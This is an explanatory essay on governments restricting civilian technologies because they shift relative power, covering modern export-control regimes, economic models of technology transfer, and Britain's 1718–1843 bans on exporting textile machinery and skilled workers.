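# Restricting civilian technologies because they shift the balance of power

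## What it means to restrict a civilian technology because it shifts power

An export control is a law that forbids or requires a licence for the transfer of listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Most export controls cover weapons and the materials and machines that go into them. But governments have also withheld civilian technologies because they feared how strong another country would become with them. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century. For most of the Cold War, the Western allies argued in a committee known as CoCom over which civilian goods the Soviet bloc should be able to buy. In the 2020s the United States has restricted advanced computer chips, and China has restricted the know-how behind batteries and solar panels.

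All of these are cases of proliferation control, which is any measure meant to keep a technology, its inputs or the knowledge behind it from spreading to more states or groups. Besides export bans, it includes limits on emigration, foreign students, investment and publication. A government imposes a control on power grounds when it restricts a technology because of the technology's effect on the relative power of states, and not because it is a weapon or part of one. Governments seldom state this motive openly, and scholars disagree about whether it can justify the harm these controls cause.

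### Three grounds for control

A government can have three reasons for keeping a technology within its borders. The technology may be a weapon, such as a missile. It may help someone make a weapon, as a centrifuge does by enriching uranium. Or it may change which states are strong without being used for weapons, because the country that has it grows richer or other countries come to depend on it. For example, the country with the best textile-spinning machines could pay for more warships.

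Military reasons for restricting technology dominate both law and scholarship. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) describe a "military significance" camp among writers on strategic goods. They quote Thomas Schelling's 1958 textbook for the camp's central assumption, that a good is strategic only if someone can use it in war or turn it into something for war. They find that American export controls still rest on this idea, because the controls depend on whether the end use or end user is military.

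Their own definition is wider. They score an asset by multiplying three factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the part of its effect on the nation that the firms or military branches handling it have no reason to take into account. Nationalization, as they use the word, is the degree to which that effect helps one nation and not its rivals. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but it fails on externality because almost any state can build or buy one. Basic medical research has large benefits beyond the laboratory that pays for it, but it fails on nationalization because those benefits reach every country. American railways between 1850 and 1890 pass on all three factors.

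In practice, concern about power is rarely the only motive for a restriction. Wealth can buy arms, so anything that enriches a rival eventually helps its army. Nearly all technologies also have some military use. Fibre-optic cable, for example, carries civilian data and, as Ding and Dafoe point out, improves missile guidance. Technologies with both civilian and military uses are usually called dual-use, a term that covers nearly everything of economic importance.

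Dual-use technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship by its size, shape and construction, but military and civilian drones often look the same, and a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a device for catching satellites. Dual-use technologies also differ in how widely an economy uses them. Long-range rockets do little besides launch satellites and deliver warheads, so limiting them disrupts few civilian businesses. Computers, by contrast, are used throughout the economy. Technologies this widespread affect national power the most, but their military uses are also the hardest to restrict separately, so a rule tight enough to keep them from the army will usually keep them from hospitals and car makers too.

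Governments also have reasons to cite the military motive when the economic one matters more. Allies are more likely to join an embargo on missile parts than one meant to limit a rival's economic growth, and world trade rules contain an exception for essential security interests but none for keeping an economic lead. Sometimes outsiders can't tell which motive matters more. In September 2020 The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* described the Trump administration as ambiguous about whether its technology controls were meant to punish China for theft, weaken its defence industry or hurt its economy over the long term. Harming the civilian economy was the more controversial aim, but because so much technology is dual-use, the controls would cause that harm whatever their aim.

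A rough test of motive is whether the government would still want the control if its rival were disarmed. If so, power is at least part of the reason. The thresholds in the control list also help. They suggest a military reason if they track what a weapon needs, but an economic one if they rise each year to keep the rival a fixed distance behind.

### Two routes from a civilian technology to power

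A civilian technology can shift power first through economic growth. Some technologies, such as electricity and computing, raise productivity across many industries. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. If a country adopts one and most of the benefit stays within its borders for some years, its economy grows faster than a rival's, and the difference compounds. A larger economy can support more soldiers, research and foreign aid, and can bear more hardship in a long dispute. A leading state that keeps the technology from its rival therefore gains power relative to the rival if the restriction slows the rival's growth more than its own.

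Each step in that argument rests on an assumption about the facts, and the weakest assumption is that the benefit stays within one country. Ding and Dafoe accept that many technical advances spread quickly and help everyone. But they argue that the gains from some advances remain geographically concentrated, and that in certain industries experience and scale protect the lead of early entrants. For example, Chinese aircraft engine makers remained behind the top producers despite state support, because research costs were high and learning curves were steep.

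The second route is dependence, in which the supplying state gains power because others cannot do without what it sells. This requires a product with few substitutes and a chokepoint, which is a step in the supply chain that few producers can perform. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, and during the war the British blockade cut Germany off from them. Even this example, which shows the route at its strongest, had a limit, because German chemical firms went on to make nitrates from synthetic ammonia and the war lasted four years. This leverage also disappears when the target can buy an equivalent from a supplier not covered by the control, a condition called foreign availability.

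The two routes can lead to opposite policies. Someone worried about a rival's growth wants to stop selling, while someone who wants leverage wants to keep selling, because a customer with a reliable supplier has less reason to develop the product itself. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery raises the open question of whether exports in general might yield more strategic advantage than export controls, by creating dependence, discouraging domestic invention and giving the seller a chance to monitor the buyer. A government can try to pursue both aims by exporting the product and withholding the machines that make it, but this works only while the customer believes the supply will continue.

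*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models the growth route as a formal game between two countries. First, the more advanced country (the leader) decides whether to offer its technology to the other (the laggard). Each country then divides its resources between arms and consumption goods, and its level of technology multiplies its resources for both purposes. With some probability there is peace, and each country consumes what it made. Otherwise there is conflict, and all the consumption goods go into a common pool, from which each country takes a share equal to its share of the arms.

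Sharing enlarges the pool, which benefits both countries, but it also leads both to arm more. Whether the leader gains overall depends on how far behind the laggard is. If conflict is certain, the bleakest case, and the leader's resources times its technology equal 100, the equations give the leader a payoff of about 54 against a laggard at 10. If the laggard rises to 20, the leader's payoff drops to 42, because a country that poor puts all its resources into arms. Even if the laggard rises to 100, the leader gets only 50, so it refuses to share. Against a laggard that starts at 40, though, the leader's initial payoff is only 35, and it would gain by sharing everything. In general, Camacho and colleagues find that leaders are more likely to block a transfer when the gap is wide, when peace is less secure and when the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. Cross-border patents from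 1995 to 2018 fit this pattern. Flows from leaders to laggards were smaller than other flows where there was conflict (measured by sanctions), where the gap was wider and where the laggard had less capacity to absorb technology.

This model gives supporters of controls on power grounds two reasons for doubt. First, it most favours sharing with the competitor closest behind the leader, which is the one great powers tend to restrict. Second, according to a footnote, the leader is always willing to share technology that improves only the production of butter. All the danger comes through guns, so in this model the power ground for restriction is the military ground with a longer delay. A separate case for restricting purely civilian technology would need some way for a rich rival to do harm without arming, and dependence is the obvious candidate.

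### Relative gains, and what they cost

A relative gain is an improvement in a state's position compared with a rival's, while an absolute gain is an improvement in its own wealth, whatever happens to anyone else. The Open University illustrates the difference with a proposed trade deal between the United States and China. A US government that cares about absolute gains asks whether the deal will make the country better off, while one that cares about relative gains asks whether the country will gain more than China.

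Restricting a civilian technology to limit a rival's power usually makes both sides poorer, so it only makes sense to a government that cares about its position relative to the rival. Suppose two states have equal economies, and without a control one would grow at 3% a year and its rival at 5%. If the first state imposes a control, it loses sales and foreign expertise and grows at 2.8%, while the rival loses the technology and grows at 4.5%. The rival still pulls ahead, but more slowly.

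| After 20 years | State's growth | Rival's growth | Rival's economy as a multiple of the state's | State's income compared with no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.47 | – |
| Control works as planned | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.39 | 3.8% lower |
| Rival finds substitutes | 2.8% | 4.8% | 1.47 | 3.8% lower |

If the control works, the rival is about 9% poorer than it would have been, and its lead is smaller but not gone. It needs about 23 and a half years to reach the position it would otherwise have reached in 20, so the state has paid 3.8% of its income to delay the rival by three and a half years.

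Substitution makes the trade-off much worse. If the rival recovers three-fifths of its lost growth by smuggling, buying elsewhere or making its own, both countries are growing 0.2 points slower than before. The gap is then the same as it would be with no control, and the state has become poorer without gaining on its rival. A control's effect on the balance of power depends on the difference between the two countries' losses, and a government choosing a control has to estimate both decades ahead.

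Even if the restriction succeeds, it is worthwhile only for a government that values its relative position highly. The ratio narrows by about 5.5%, so each 1% of narrowing has to be worth roughly 0.7% of national income. That could be reasonable if the rival is likely to use its strength in a war or to extract concessions, or if a few years' delay covers a dangerous period. It is hard to defend if war is a remote prospect. Robert Powell (1991) made a similar point in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. Realists had assumed that states care about relative gains, and liberals that they care about absolute gains. Powell used a simple game to show that concern for relative gains can come from a state's circumstances, above all from whether force is a practical option, even when states ultimately want the same things.

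The number of other countries also matters. In the example, the state has fallen 3.8% behind every country that stayed out of the dispute. Duncan Snidal argued that concern with relative gains generally weakens as the number of states grows. Mosher (2003) disagreed in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that Snidal's analysis depended on two inaccurate assumptions. The loss against third countries is easier to accept when there is one dominant rival and no other serious contender.

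*Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy* (Huang, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) uses standard trade models to estimate how growth in Japan and China affected the United States. Rising productivity in those two countries lowered American income relative to theirs but raised American welfare. Both effects were modest compared with that of productivity growth at home. By these estimates, if the American government had held Japan and China back, the United States would have kept a bigger share of a smaller world economy, and its citizens would have been somewhat worse off. However, welfare in these models means real income and does not include safety, so someone who expects a war can accept the estimates and still want the restriction.

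### Monopoly or adoption

The growth route rests on the assumption that keeping a technology to oneself is a good way to stay ahead. Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the paper on strategic assets, disputes this in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the winners were the countries that adopted a general-purpose technology most widely, wherever it was invented. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's statement of the older view, that great powers have achieved hegemony "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

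Ding draws his evidence from three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. Britain led the first because it had many engineers and mechanics who could put machinery to work in a wide range of trades. In the second, Germany made the famous discoveries in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools through its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy. In each case Ding credits institutions that trained ordinary engineers in large numbers, from the night lectures of the British mechanics' institutes to university degrees in computer science. He concludes that American policymakers are fixated on stopping leaks to China when they should be widening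 their own country's base of skills, and that turning away Chinese students is self-destructive.

The Japanese case best separates the two theories, but David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation for it. He argues that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and could never have matched it. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger because in the early 1990s it reached about 85% of American income per head and 71% of American output. Ding is right about that, but Japan's slow growth since then could have several causes. Kang blames political complacency and the absence of economic reform.

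If Ding is correct, guarding the secrets of a few leading laboratories achieves little, but denial may still be useful. A rival needs equipment in quantity and people to run it before it can adopt a technology widely, so restricting these would hinder the adoption that Ding thinks is decisive. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen come close to this point in their review of the book, which they fault for neglecting political barriers to diffusion (the spread of a technology and its adoption by users). They ask whether reliance on foreign platforms and supply chains could hold a country back, and whether artificial intelligence might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

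A control broad enough to slow adoption across a whole economy gives up a far larger market than a control on a handful of frontier products, which loses a few firms some sales. It also needs many more countries to join in, and it has to start early. Drezner complains that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until long afterwards, and that the productivity gains arrive decades after the invention, further off than politicians plan. Ding points to patent-based methods that might identify such technologies sooner. These methods would need to be accurate, because a government that restricts the wrong technology takes the full economic loss and gains nothing.

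### Fairness and provocation

Some objections would remain even if denial worked perfectly, including that it is unfair to poorer countries. Foreign technology is one of the main ways these countries become less poor, and a restriction meant to limit a country's power can cut off its access even if it has done nothing wrong. Camacho and colleagues describe a "low-technology trap", in which a country stays technologically behind because a more advanced one, fearing future conflict, blocks the transfer that would let it catch up. In their model, the countries furthest behind are the most likely to fall into this trap.

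A state facing weapons controls can at least do something to gain access to the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounce the bomb, and they can admit inspectors to prove they have done so. A state facing controls on power grounds has no comparable remedy, because the controlling state objects to its growth. The Diplomat's article uses Schelling's terms to draw a related distinction between sanctions, which usually try to coerce a government into changing its behaviour, and export controls, which are closer to brute force and simply inflict damage. The fairness objection is weaker when the target is a great power with its own laboratories and alternative suppliers, and strongest for small countries that broad controls affect by accident.

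The other objection is that denial may bring about the conflict it is supposed to prevent. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders decided to fight while they still had fuel. Oil is a commodity, and Japan was already at war in China, so the parallel with a slow restriction on civilian technology is loose. But a state that expects a rival's policy to leave it weaker in ten years still has a reason to act sooner, and if it can never satisfy the rival's terms, it has little reason to restrain itself.

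Supporters of controls can answer that letting a rival grow is also dangerous. In slides for their study, Huang and colleagues note that large changes in nations' relative economic size have often come with heightened geopolitical tension, as when Germany and the United States overtook Britain. That is a correlation, and Britain fought Germany but allied with the United States. This history doesn't clearly show whether obstruction would have made matters better or worse.

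### How export controls work

Export controls work in much the same way whatever the reason for them. A government publishes a list of goods, software and technical knowledge, usually with performance thresholds. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. American law goes further than most by treating the release of controlled knowledge to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The fundamental research exclusion normally exempts research meant for open publication. The president's authority over export controls goes back to the Supreme Court's 1936 decision in *Curtiss-Wright*, and Congress renewed and broadened it in the Export Control Reform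 Act of 2018.

One country's list of controlled goods is rarely enough, because buyers can go to suppliers in other countries. Four multilateral regimes coordinate the lists of supplier states, and all four grew out of concerns about weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and lasers. None of the four is a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, and each member then issues or refuses licences under its own law.

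Wassenaar comes closest to covering civilian technology, but its stated concern is military capabilities that could upset regional or international security. Nothing in its text supports restricting a technology because it would make a rival rich. The rival may also be a member, since Russia joined three of the four regimes, including Wassenaar, and China joined the nuclear one. States that want to restrict a technology because it shifts power have therefore had to act alone or with allies.

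Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, describe four ways to organise a control. A single state may try to hold a monopoly; a bloc may share technology among friends and withhold it from adversaries; suppliers of dangerous goods may agree on whom to refuse; or suppliers and users may agree on rules for acceptable use, with inspection. During the Cold War, they write, the main American objective was to maximise the military, economic and technological power of the United States and its allies relative to the communist countries, so its controls were effectively restrictions on power grounds. Controls on advanced conventional technology had limited success. The cooperative arrangements for nuclear technology were formally weaker but proved more stable. Later attempts to deny technology to determined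 states slowed them but rarely stopped them, and also spurred them to develop their own industries.

Gallagher and colleagues then ask whether denial would be feasible and desirable for each of five emerging technologies. Physical goods offer a chokepoint when only a few suppliers make a critical part. They expect attempts to deny technology that is almost entirely software to fail, because it has no such chokepoint. Quantum computing and quantum sensing looked controllable for a limited time, but the security risk was not clear enough to outweigh the benefits of private development. Computer vision looked worth controlling to some people but had already spread too far. Only hypersonic weapons, which are not a civilian technology, passed both tests, and only if the purpose was to keep them from additional countries. These are judgements from 2023, and Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge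 that others would make different ones.

### Access and capability

Controls act mainly on access, and a country with access to a technology may still be unable to use it. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. The first is diffusion, in a narrower sense than usual, when new users obtain the device or the plans. Export controls, sabotage and computer security limit this stage. The second is adoption, when users put the technology into production or widespread use. Adoption fails when they lack the surrounding industry or tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot write down. The third is integration, when users alter existing systems to take in the technology. Integration fails because of complexity, bad management or lack of interest. The fourth is stabilization, when other states respond with measures to contain the effects.

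Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. His main case is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge designs from the European consortium Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Access to the design was not enough, because Urenco had already abandoned it, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine in favour of the stolen one, which Scott Kemp estimates took it six years. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Because all of Khan's customers used the same parts, Western intelligence could follow the shipments, and in 2003 it tracked a cargo for Libya from the factory until it was intercepted at sea. North Korea is a partial exception, because it chose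 a better design and moved quickly to make the parts at home. However, its first bomb test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on Khan's centrifuges.

If leaks help the recipient so little, a leading state loses less from each leak than it fears. It also gains less from preventing one, since the rival might have failed with the technology anyway. Any estimate of a control's benefit should therefore use lower growth figures.

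The lesson of the centrifuges does not apply directly to civilian industry, however, because tacit knowledge moves far more easily there. Khan's customers worked in secret, with few suppliers and nobody to ask for help. A manufacturer that openly buys a foreign machine gets instructions and repairs from the seller, and often an engineer to set it up. If one firm fails with the machine, a competitor may succeed. The knowledge travels mostly with people who change jobs or emigrate, and a ban on machines alone does not stop them.

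## Britain's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers, 1718 to 1843

In 1718 the British Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for employers abroad. It banned the export of textile tools from 1749, and later of whole machines, and did not lift the last of these restrictions until 1843. Spinning machines had no military use, but the ban's supporters feared that foreigners would obtain Britain's improved machines and compete with its manufacturers. The mathematician Charles Babbage gave this as the official reason for the ban in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing.

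The ban is the clearest early precedent for restricting a civilian technology on economic grounds. It outlasted the wars with Napoleon by 28 years, and the members of Parliament who defended it in the 1820s worried about competition from foreign mills rather than military threats. But they seldom mentioned the balance of power, and the mill owners who lobbied for the ban were protecting their own profits. The idea that a richer Britain would also be stronger was at most an unspoken part of the case.

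### The laws and their penalties

The historian David Jeremy counts ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery between 1695 and 1799 in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973). The first concerned the hosiery trade. The 1718 act covered many more trades, but it applied only to people, not machinery. Anyone who enticed a worker in wool, metal, clockmaking or another craft to go abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison, or twelve months for a second offence. Workers already practising their trade abroad had six months to come home once a British ambassador or consul warned them. If they stayed, they forfeited their property in Britain, could no longer inherit any, and became aliens in law. If one witness swore that a worker was preparing to leave, a magistrate could demand security from him and jail him if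 he refused. In April 1814 the government reprinted these rules in its official newspaper for anyone "ignorant of the Penalties". Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reproduces the notice.

The 1749 act raised the fine for recruiting to £500 per worker, with a year in prison, and to £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. It covered every manufacturing trade in Britain and Ireland. It also banned the export of tools for making wool or silk, and offenders lost the tools and paid £200. A ship's captain who knowingly took them on board was fined £100, and a customs officer who let them through was fined the same amount and lost his job.

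Parliament expanded the ban as the cotton industry grew. In 1774 it added tools for making cotton and linen. In 1781 it added textile machines of every kind and their parts, models and plans, which made the ban an early control on information as well as goods. An act of 1782 covered calico-printing workers and their blocks and plates. Further acts in 1785 and 1786 dealt with the metal trades and with equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. Parliament also made exceptions, allowing the export of cards, the wire brushes that straightened fibres before spinning, because making them for export gave people work.

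### Enforcement

The Board of Trade, which oversaw commercial policy, coordinated the effort. Customs officers searched outgoing ships and received half the auction price of any machinery they seized. Consuls delivered the warnings to emigrants.

Workers got past this system by lying to customs officers, who put suspected artisans on oath. William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1824 that the law "had led to nothing else but perjury" (Hansard, *Artizans Machinery Combination Laws*). Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he took a false oath to leave Britain. He answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath. Jeremy, who quotes the letter, notes that few such cases left a record.

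The law deterred emigrants from returning more effectively than it stopped workers from leaving. In May 1824, a parliamentary committee chaired by the radical MP Joseph Hume reported that many artisans abroad wanted to come home but wrongly believed they would be punished. In its resolutions, printed in Hansard, the committee also stated that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop a determined worker from leaving.

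Machines were easier to stop than people, but customs officers could not reliably tell a banned machine from a permitted one. Smugglers split machines into parts and moved them through the coastal trade. If officers seized some of the parts, the owner could buy them back at auction for almost nothing, because they were worthless to anyone else, and ship them again. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, the Manchester MP Mark Philips described a man who had exported 500 banned "spiral cutters", used for finishing woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters. Another exporter, refused a licence by the Board of Trade, told the official that the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway. Foreign governments also helped the smugglers. According to Hume, France charged 35% duty on English machines that Britain allowed out, but readily admitted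 a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled.

The patent system also worked against the ban. An inventor had to describe a patented machine clearly enough for another machinist to build it. Any foreigner could get a copy of that description from the government, even though exporting plans was a crime.

From the mid-1820s the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery. Its president, William Huskisson, told the Commons in 1826 that he allowed bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and refused modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity (Hansard). But Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, said in 1841 that in practice officials judged machines by weight and passed any driven by a screw an inch and a half thick.

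Tennent thought the treatment of "tools" was a worse mistake. Manufacturers could freely export lathes, drills and planing machines under that name, though these were used to make other machines and some were twenty or thirty feet long. He compared this to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. Philips had heard from a machine maker that each year's exports of tools would equip eight or ten of the country's largest machine works. Britain restricted exports of machines but not of the equipment for making them, the opposite of what a government trying to preserve a lead would normally do.

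### The Philadelphia mule and Samuel Slater

Getting a machine out of Britain did not guarantee that anyone could use it. In 1783 a spinning mule reached Philadelphia, where a mechanic named Joseph Hague tried to assemble it and failed. The mule, which Samuel Crompton had invented in 1779, stretched and twisted cotton on a moving carriage and could spin very fine yarn. Hague had built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia soon after sailing from Liverpool in May 1774. But the jenny was a simpler machine, worked by hand, and Hague had left England five years before the mule was invented.

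Samuel Slater, by contrast, arrived with no machine but knew how to build one. He had apprenticed in the Derbyshire mills of Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton continuously by water power. Jeremy recounts that Slater read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder and was supporting a society to promote manufactures, and he decided to emigrate. (The reward was £100. Earlier the same year, Pennsylvania had itself banned the export of manufacturing machinery for two years.) He left in 1789 without drawings. In Rhode Island he joined the merchant Moses Brown, who owned imitations of Arkwright's machines that did not work properly. By the end of 1790 Slater had rebuilt them with the help of local craftsmen, and the mill at Pawtucket was spinning.

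Incomplete knowledge of British machines led to incomplete copies. In 1790 William Pollard of Philadelphia sought a patent for a water frame modelled on Arkwright's. Arkwright's had four pairs of rollers for drawing out the cotton, but Pollard's appears to have had only two, which would have limited how far it could draw the fibres. Pollard's machine did have a mechanism for winding yarn evenly onto the bobbin, an English improvement that Arkwright's original lacked. He had seen or been told about this newer device but had missed a basic part of the original design.

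Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, succeeded with less practical experience than either Hague or Pollard. He obtained the power loom's design while visiting British mills in 1810 and 1811, then developed a working loom at home with the mechanic Paul Moody. By then New England had mechanics who had spent twenty years building and repairing spinning machines, so Lowell did not need to bring a weaver. British loom designs also reached America by other routes. In the spring of 1814 a cotton firm looking for power looms found three in Philadelphia. One, belonging to Thomas Siddall, had a device for stopping the loom when the shuttle jammed, and an English engineer living in the city recognised the device as one a Scotsman had patented in 1796.

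Jeremy concludes from cases like these that when a technology first arrives in a country, it needs an informed mechanic as well as the hardware. Once local people have adopted it and adapted it to their needs, they can pick up later improvements from drawings, books or sample machines. The users of stolen centrifuge designs were slowed by a lack of the mechanic's unwritten skill, but in an open industry that skill accumulates, because each emigrant mechanic trained others. A control on people therefore had most effect in the early years, before there were such mechanics abroad.

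### Whether a drawing was enough

Expert witnesses before the committees of 1824 and 1825 disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy British machines. Henry Maudslay, the leading London engineer, and others from the capital thought the French could copy Britain's improved textile machines using only the drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought even a model was inadequate and a foreign builder needed a full-size example, a "pattern machine". William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, took a middle position, saying that the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work".

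The answer mattered because the ban was pointless if drawings were enough. Each side also had a stake in its answer, since machine makers generally wanted to export machinery and mill owners generally opposed it. Jeremy offers a better explanation for the split. No London engineer had built much textile machinery by then, and Maudslay was generalising from his own workshop, where he had developed precision tools for cutting metal. Craftsmen around Manchester still did more of the work by hand. Maudslay probably overestimated what foreign rivals could do before they acquired tools like his.

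If Jeremy is right, both groups described real conditions, but the manufacturers' description was becoming outdated. Precision tools put some of the craftsman's skill into the machine. Philips said in 1841 that the new tools saved foreign mechanics the long apprenticeships they would otherwise have needed. The free export of tools thus undermined the one barrier that had worked in Philadelphia.

Meanwhile, French employers kept recruiting English workers. Witnesses in 1824 described manufacturers or their agents visiting English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offering high wages. Once the workers were in France, employers used contracts, debts and a passport system run with the police to keep them from leaving. Some employers sent workers back to England to fetch the newest machines and recruit others.

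### The argument over repeal

Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824, with little opposition. Hume argued that a gentleman could spend his whole fortune in France, while a poor man could not take his only property, his skill, there. Huskisson agreed, and warned that once artisans could leave, it would be harder than ever to keep machines in the country. The machinery ban lasted another nineteen years because manufacturers were alarmed and ministers did not want to provoke them. The 1825 committee favoured treating machinery like other goods, but recommended leaving decisions about its export to the government's discretion for the time being.

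Babbage thought the ban sacrificed the makers of machinery to the "imagined benefit" of those who used it. The makers were fewer than the users, but they were more skilled and better paid, and he expected their numbers to grow if they could sell to the world. In December 1826, during a slump, Hume presented a petition from Manchester's machine makers, who said they were out of work and starving while the law closed foreign markets to them. An inventor with a foreign patent on a banned machine had to set up a factory abroad or sell the rights to a foreigner for a fraction of their value.

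Babbage argued that the users gained little in return. He imagined two manufacturers selling in the same market, one in a rich country with excellent machines and one in a poor country with cheap labour. The first improves his machine and cuts his price. The second notices the lower price and tries working harder, then looks for the cause by examining the cloth, writing letters, travelling, and questioning workmen who may deceive him. Even with perfect drawings, he has to build the machine at home, where it will be more expensive and less well made. If all this takes only two or three years, the first manufacturer has already recovered much of his outlay and can cut his price again. Babbage concluded that the lead came from continual improvement, so a foreigner who bought the current machine would still be behind. He added that machine makers would serve their nearest customers first anyway.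 London firms charged foreigners 5% to 25% more, partly because they often had to send a good workman to assemble the machine and he might not come back.

This argument holds only if the home industry keeps improving faster than its customers can learn. Babbage quoted the 1825 committee's report, in which several witnesses expected British manufacturers to keep their superiority "for ages" even if Europe had every British tool. In 1841 Philips listed large machine works in France, Belgium, Switzerland, Saxony, Prussia and Russia, and said that some of the most important improvements in cotton spinning now came from the United States.

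The ban's defenders included serious economists. Colonel Robert Torrens generally supported free trade, but he told the Commons in 1826 that a country should keep for itself any exclusive advantage, natural or acquired, because such advantages made it wealthy. He would have put a 50% duty on exported coal for the same reason. Britain was in a storm, he said, and should "keep the ropes tight, and let nothing go". Sir Henry Parnell replied that machinery would make other countries richer and that Britain would share in the benefit, which is how someone unconcerned with relative gains would argue. Henry Warburton disputed that Britain's advantage was exclusive. He said that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe and that encyclopaedias printed drawings of it. Robert Peel, the home secretary, answered that the encyclopaedia in question dated from 1821 and the machines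 had improved since. When Warburton called out that the improvements must then be secrets, Peel asked why the country should not profit from its secrets for as long as possible.

Torrens and Peel had a reasonable case for the ban if the government could enforce it. Tennent doubted that it could, but he gave the best figures in support of the ban. A new linen mill at Ghent had cost about £8 per spindle, while better machinery cost between £4 10s and £5 per spindle in Belfast, and less in England. Free export would let Belgian spinners buy better equipment for less, and British spinners would lose a real, if temporary, advantage. Manufacturers also pointed to Scotland, which had bought all its first cotton machines from Lancashire and soon learned to make its own. Several members saw superior machinery as compensation for the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and so made food and labour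 more expensive in Britain than on the Continent.

The ban finally ended because it had failed in practice. By 1839 and 1840 the linen spinners were willing to give it up if that would persuade France not to tax their yarn. Parliament repealed it in August 1843. Hansard records a speaker in the Lords setting aside the question of whether exporting machinery was good or bad and saying that it was "absolutely impossible to prohibit it".

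### Did the ban slow Britain's rivals?

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concluded from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite officials' great ingenuity. This conclusion concerns enforcement, and a ban that people evade can still delay them or cost them money.

The ban certainly cost foreign buyers money. The machine makers' own pamphlet, quoted in the 1841 debate, put the average charge for smuggling out a whole cotton mill's machinery at 25%. The machine makers wanted repeal and had reason to make smuggling sound routine, but another member independently mentioned a company at Cambrai that would deliver any British machine to the Continent for the same surcharge. For a mill with £60,000 worth of machinery, a size one member used as an example, the charge would be £15,000. The ban therefore worked much like a 25% export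 tax, except that the money went to smugglers instead of the Treasury.

A tax of that kind also protects foreign producers of the same goods. If a smuggled British machine cost a quarter more, a maker in Ghent or Berlin could raise his price by up to that much and still find buyers. Tennent believed the refusal to export had given foreign machine makers a stimulus they might never otherwise have had. He had visited a works in Hamburg where the director, workmen, tools, models, iron and even coal were English. The higher price would hold back foreign mills for a few years, but over a few decades it would help create the foreign machine industry that made the ban useless. Nobody knows how large either effect was, and some foreign countries would have built their own machines in any case.

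The dates when machines arrived abroad don't show how much Britain's laws slowed the spread of its technology. The spinning mule reached Philadelphia only four years after its invention, so the export ban barely delayed the hardware. The lack of a mechanic delayed its use, and the emigration laws may have contributed to that lack. Mules were still uncommon in the region in 1820, when Jeremy estimates they carried 820 of the 5,728 spindles whose type he could identify, compared with 2,760 on jennies. But the mule's main advantage was in spinning fine yarn, which American mills needed less. Jeremy attributes the timing of Philadelphia's acquisitions to market forces and technical constraints as well as government efforts, and he does not separate their effects.

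Official records let historians count some of the machinery and workers involved. The Board of Trade kept books of licence applications from 1825 to 1843, and customs kept a register of seizures from 1825. Permitted exports of machinery rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, according to Parliament's returns. The best lists of people are the British emigration returns of 1773 to 1776 and the American register of enemy aliens from the War of 1812. These sources omit machines smuggled out undetected, artisans who lied about their trade, and those who obeyed the law and stayed in Britain. There is also no good comparison group for measuring the ban's effect, because it applied to every foreign country at once.

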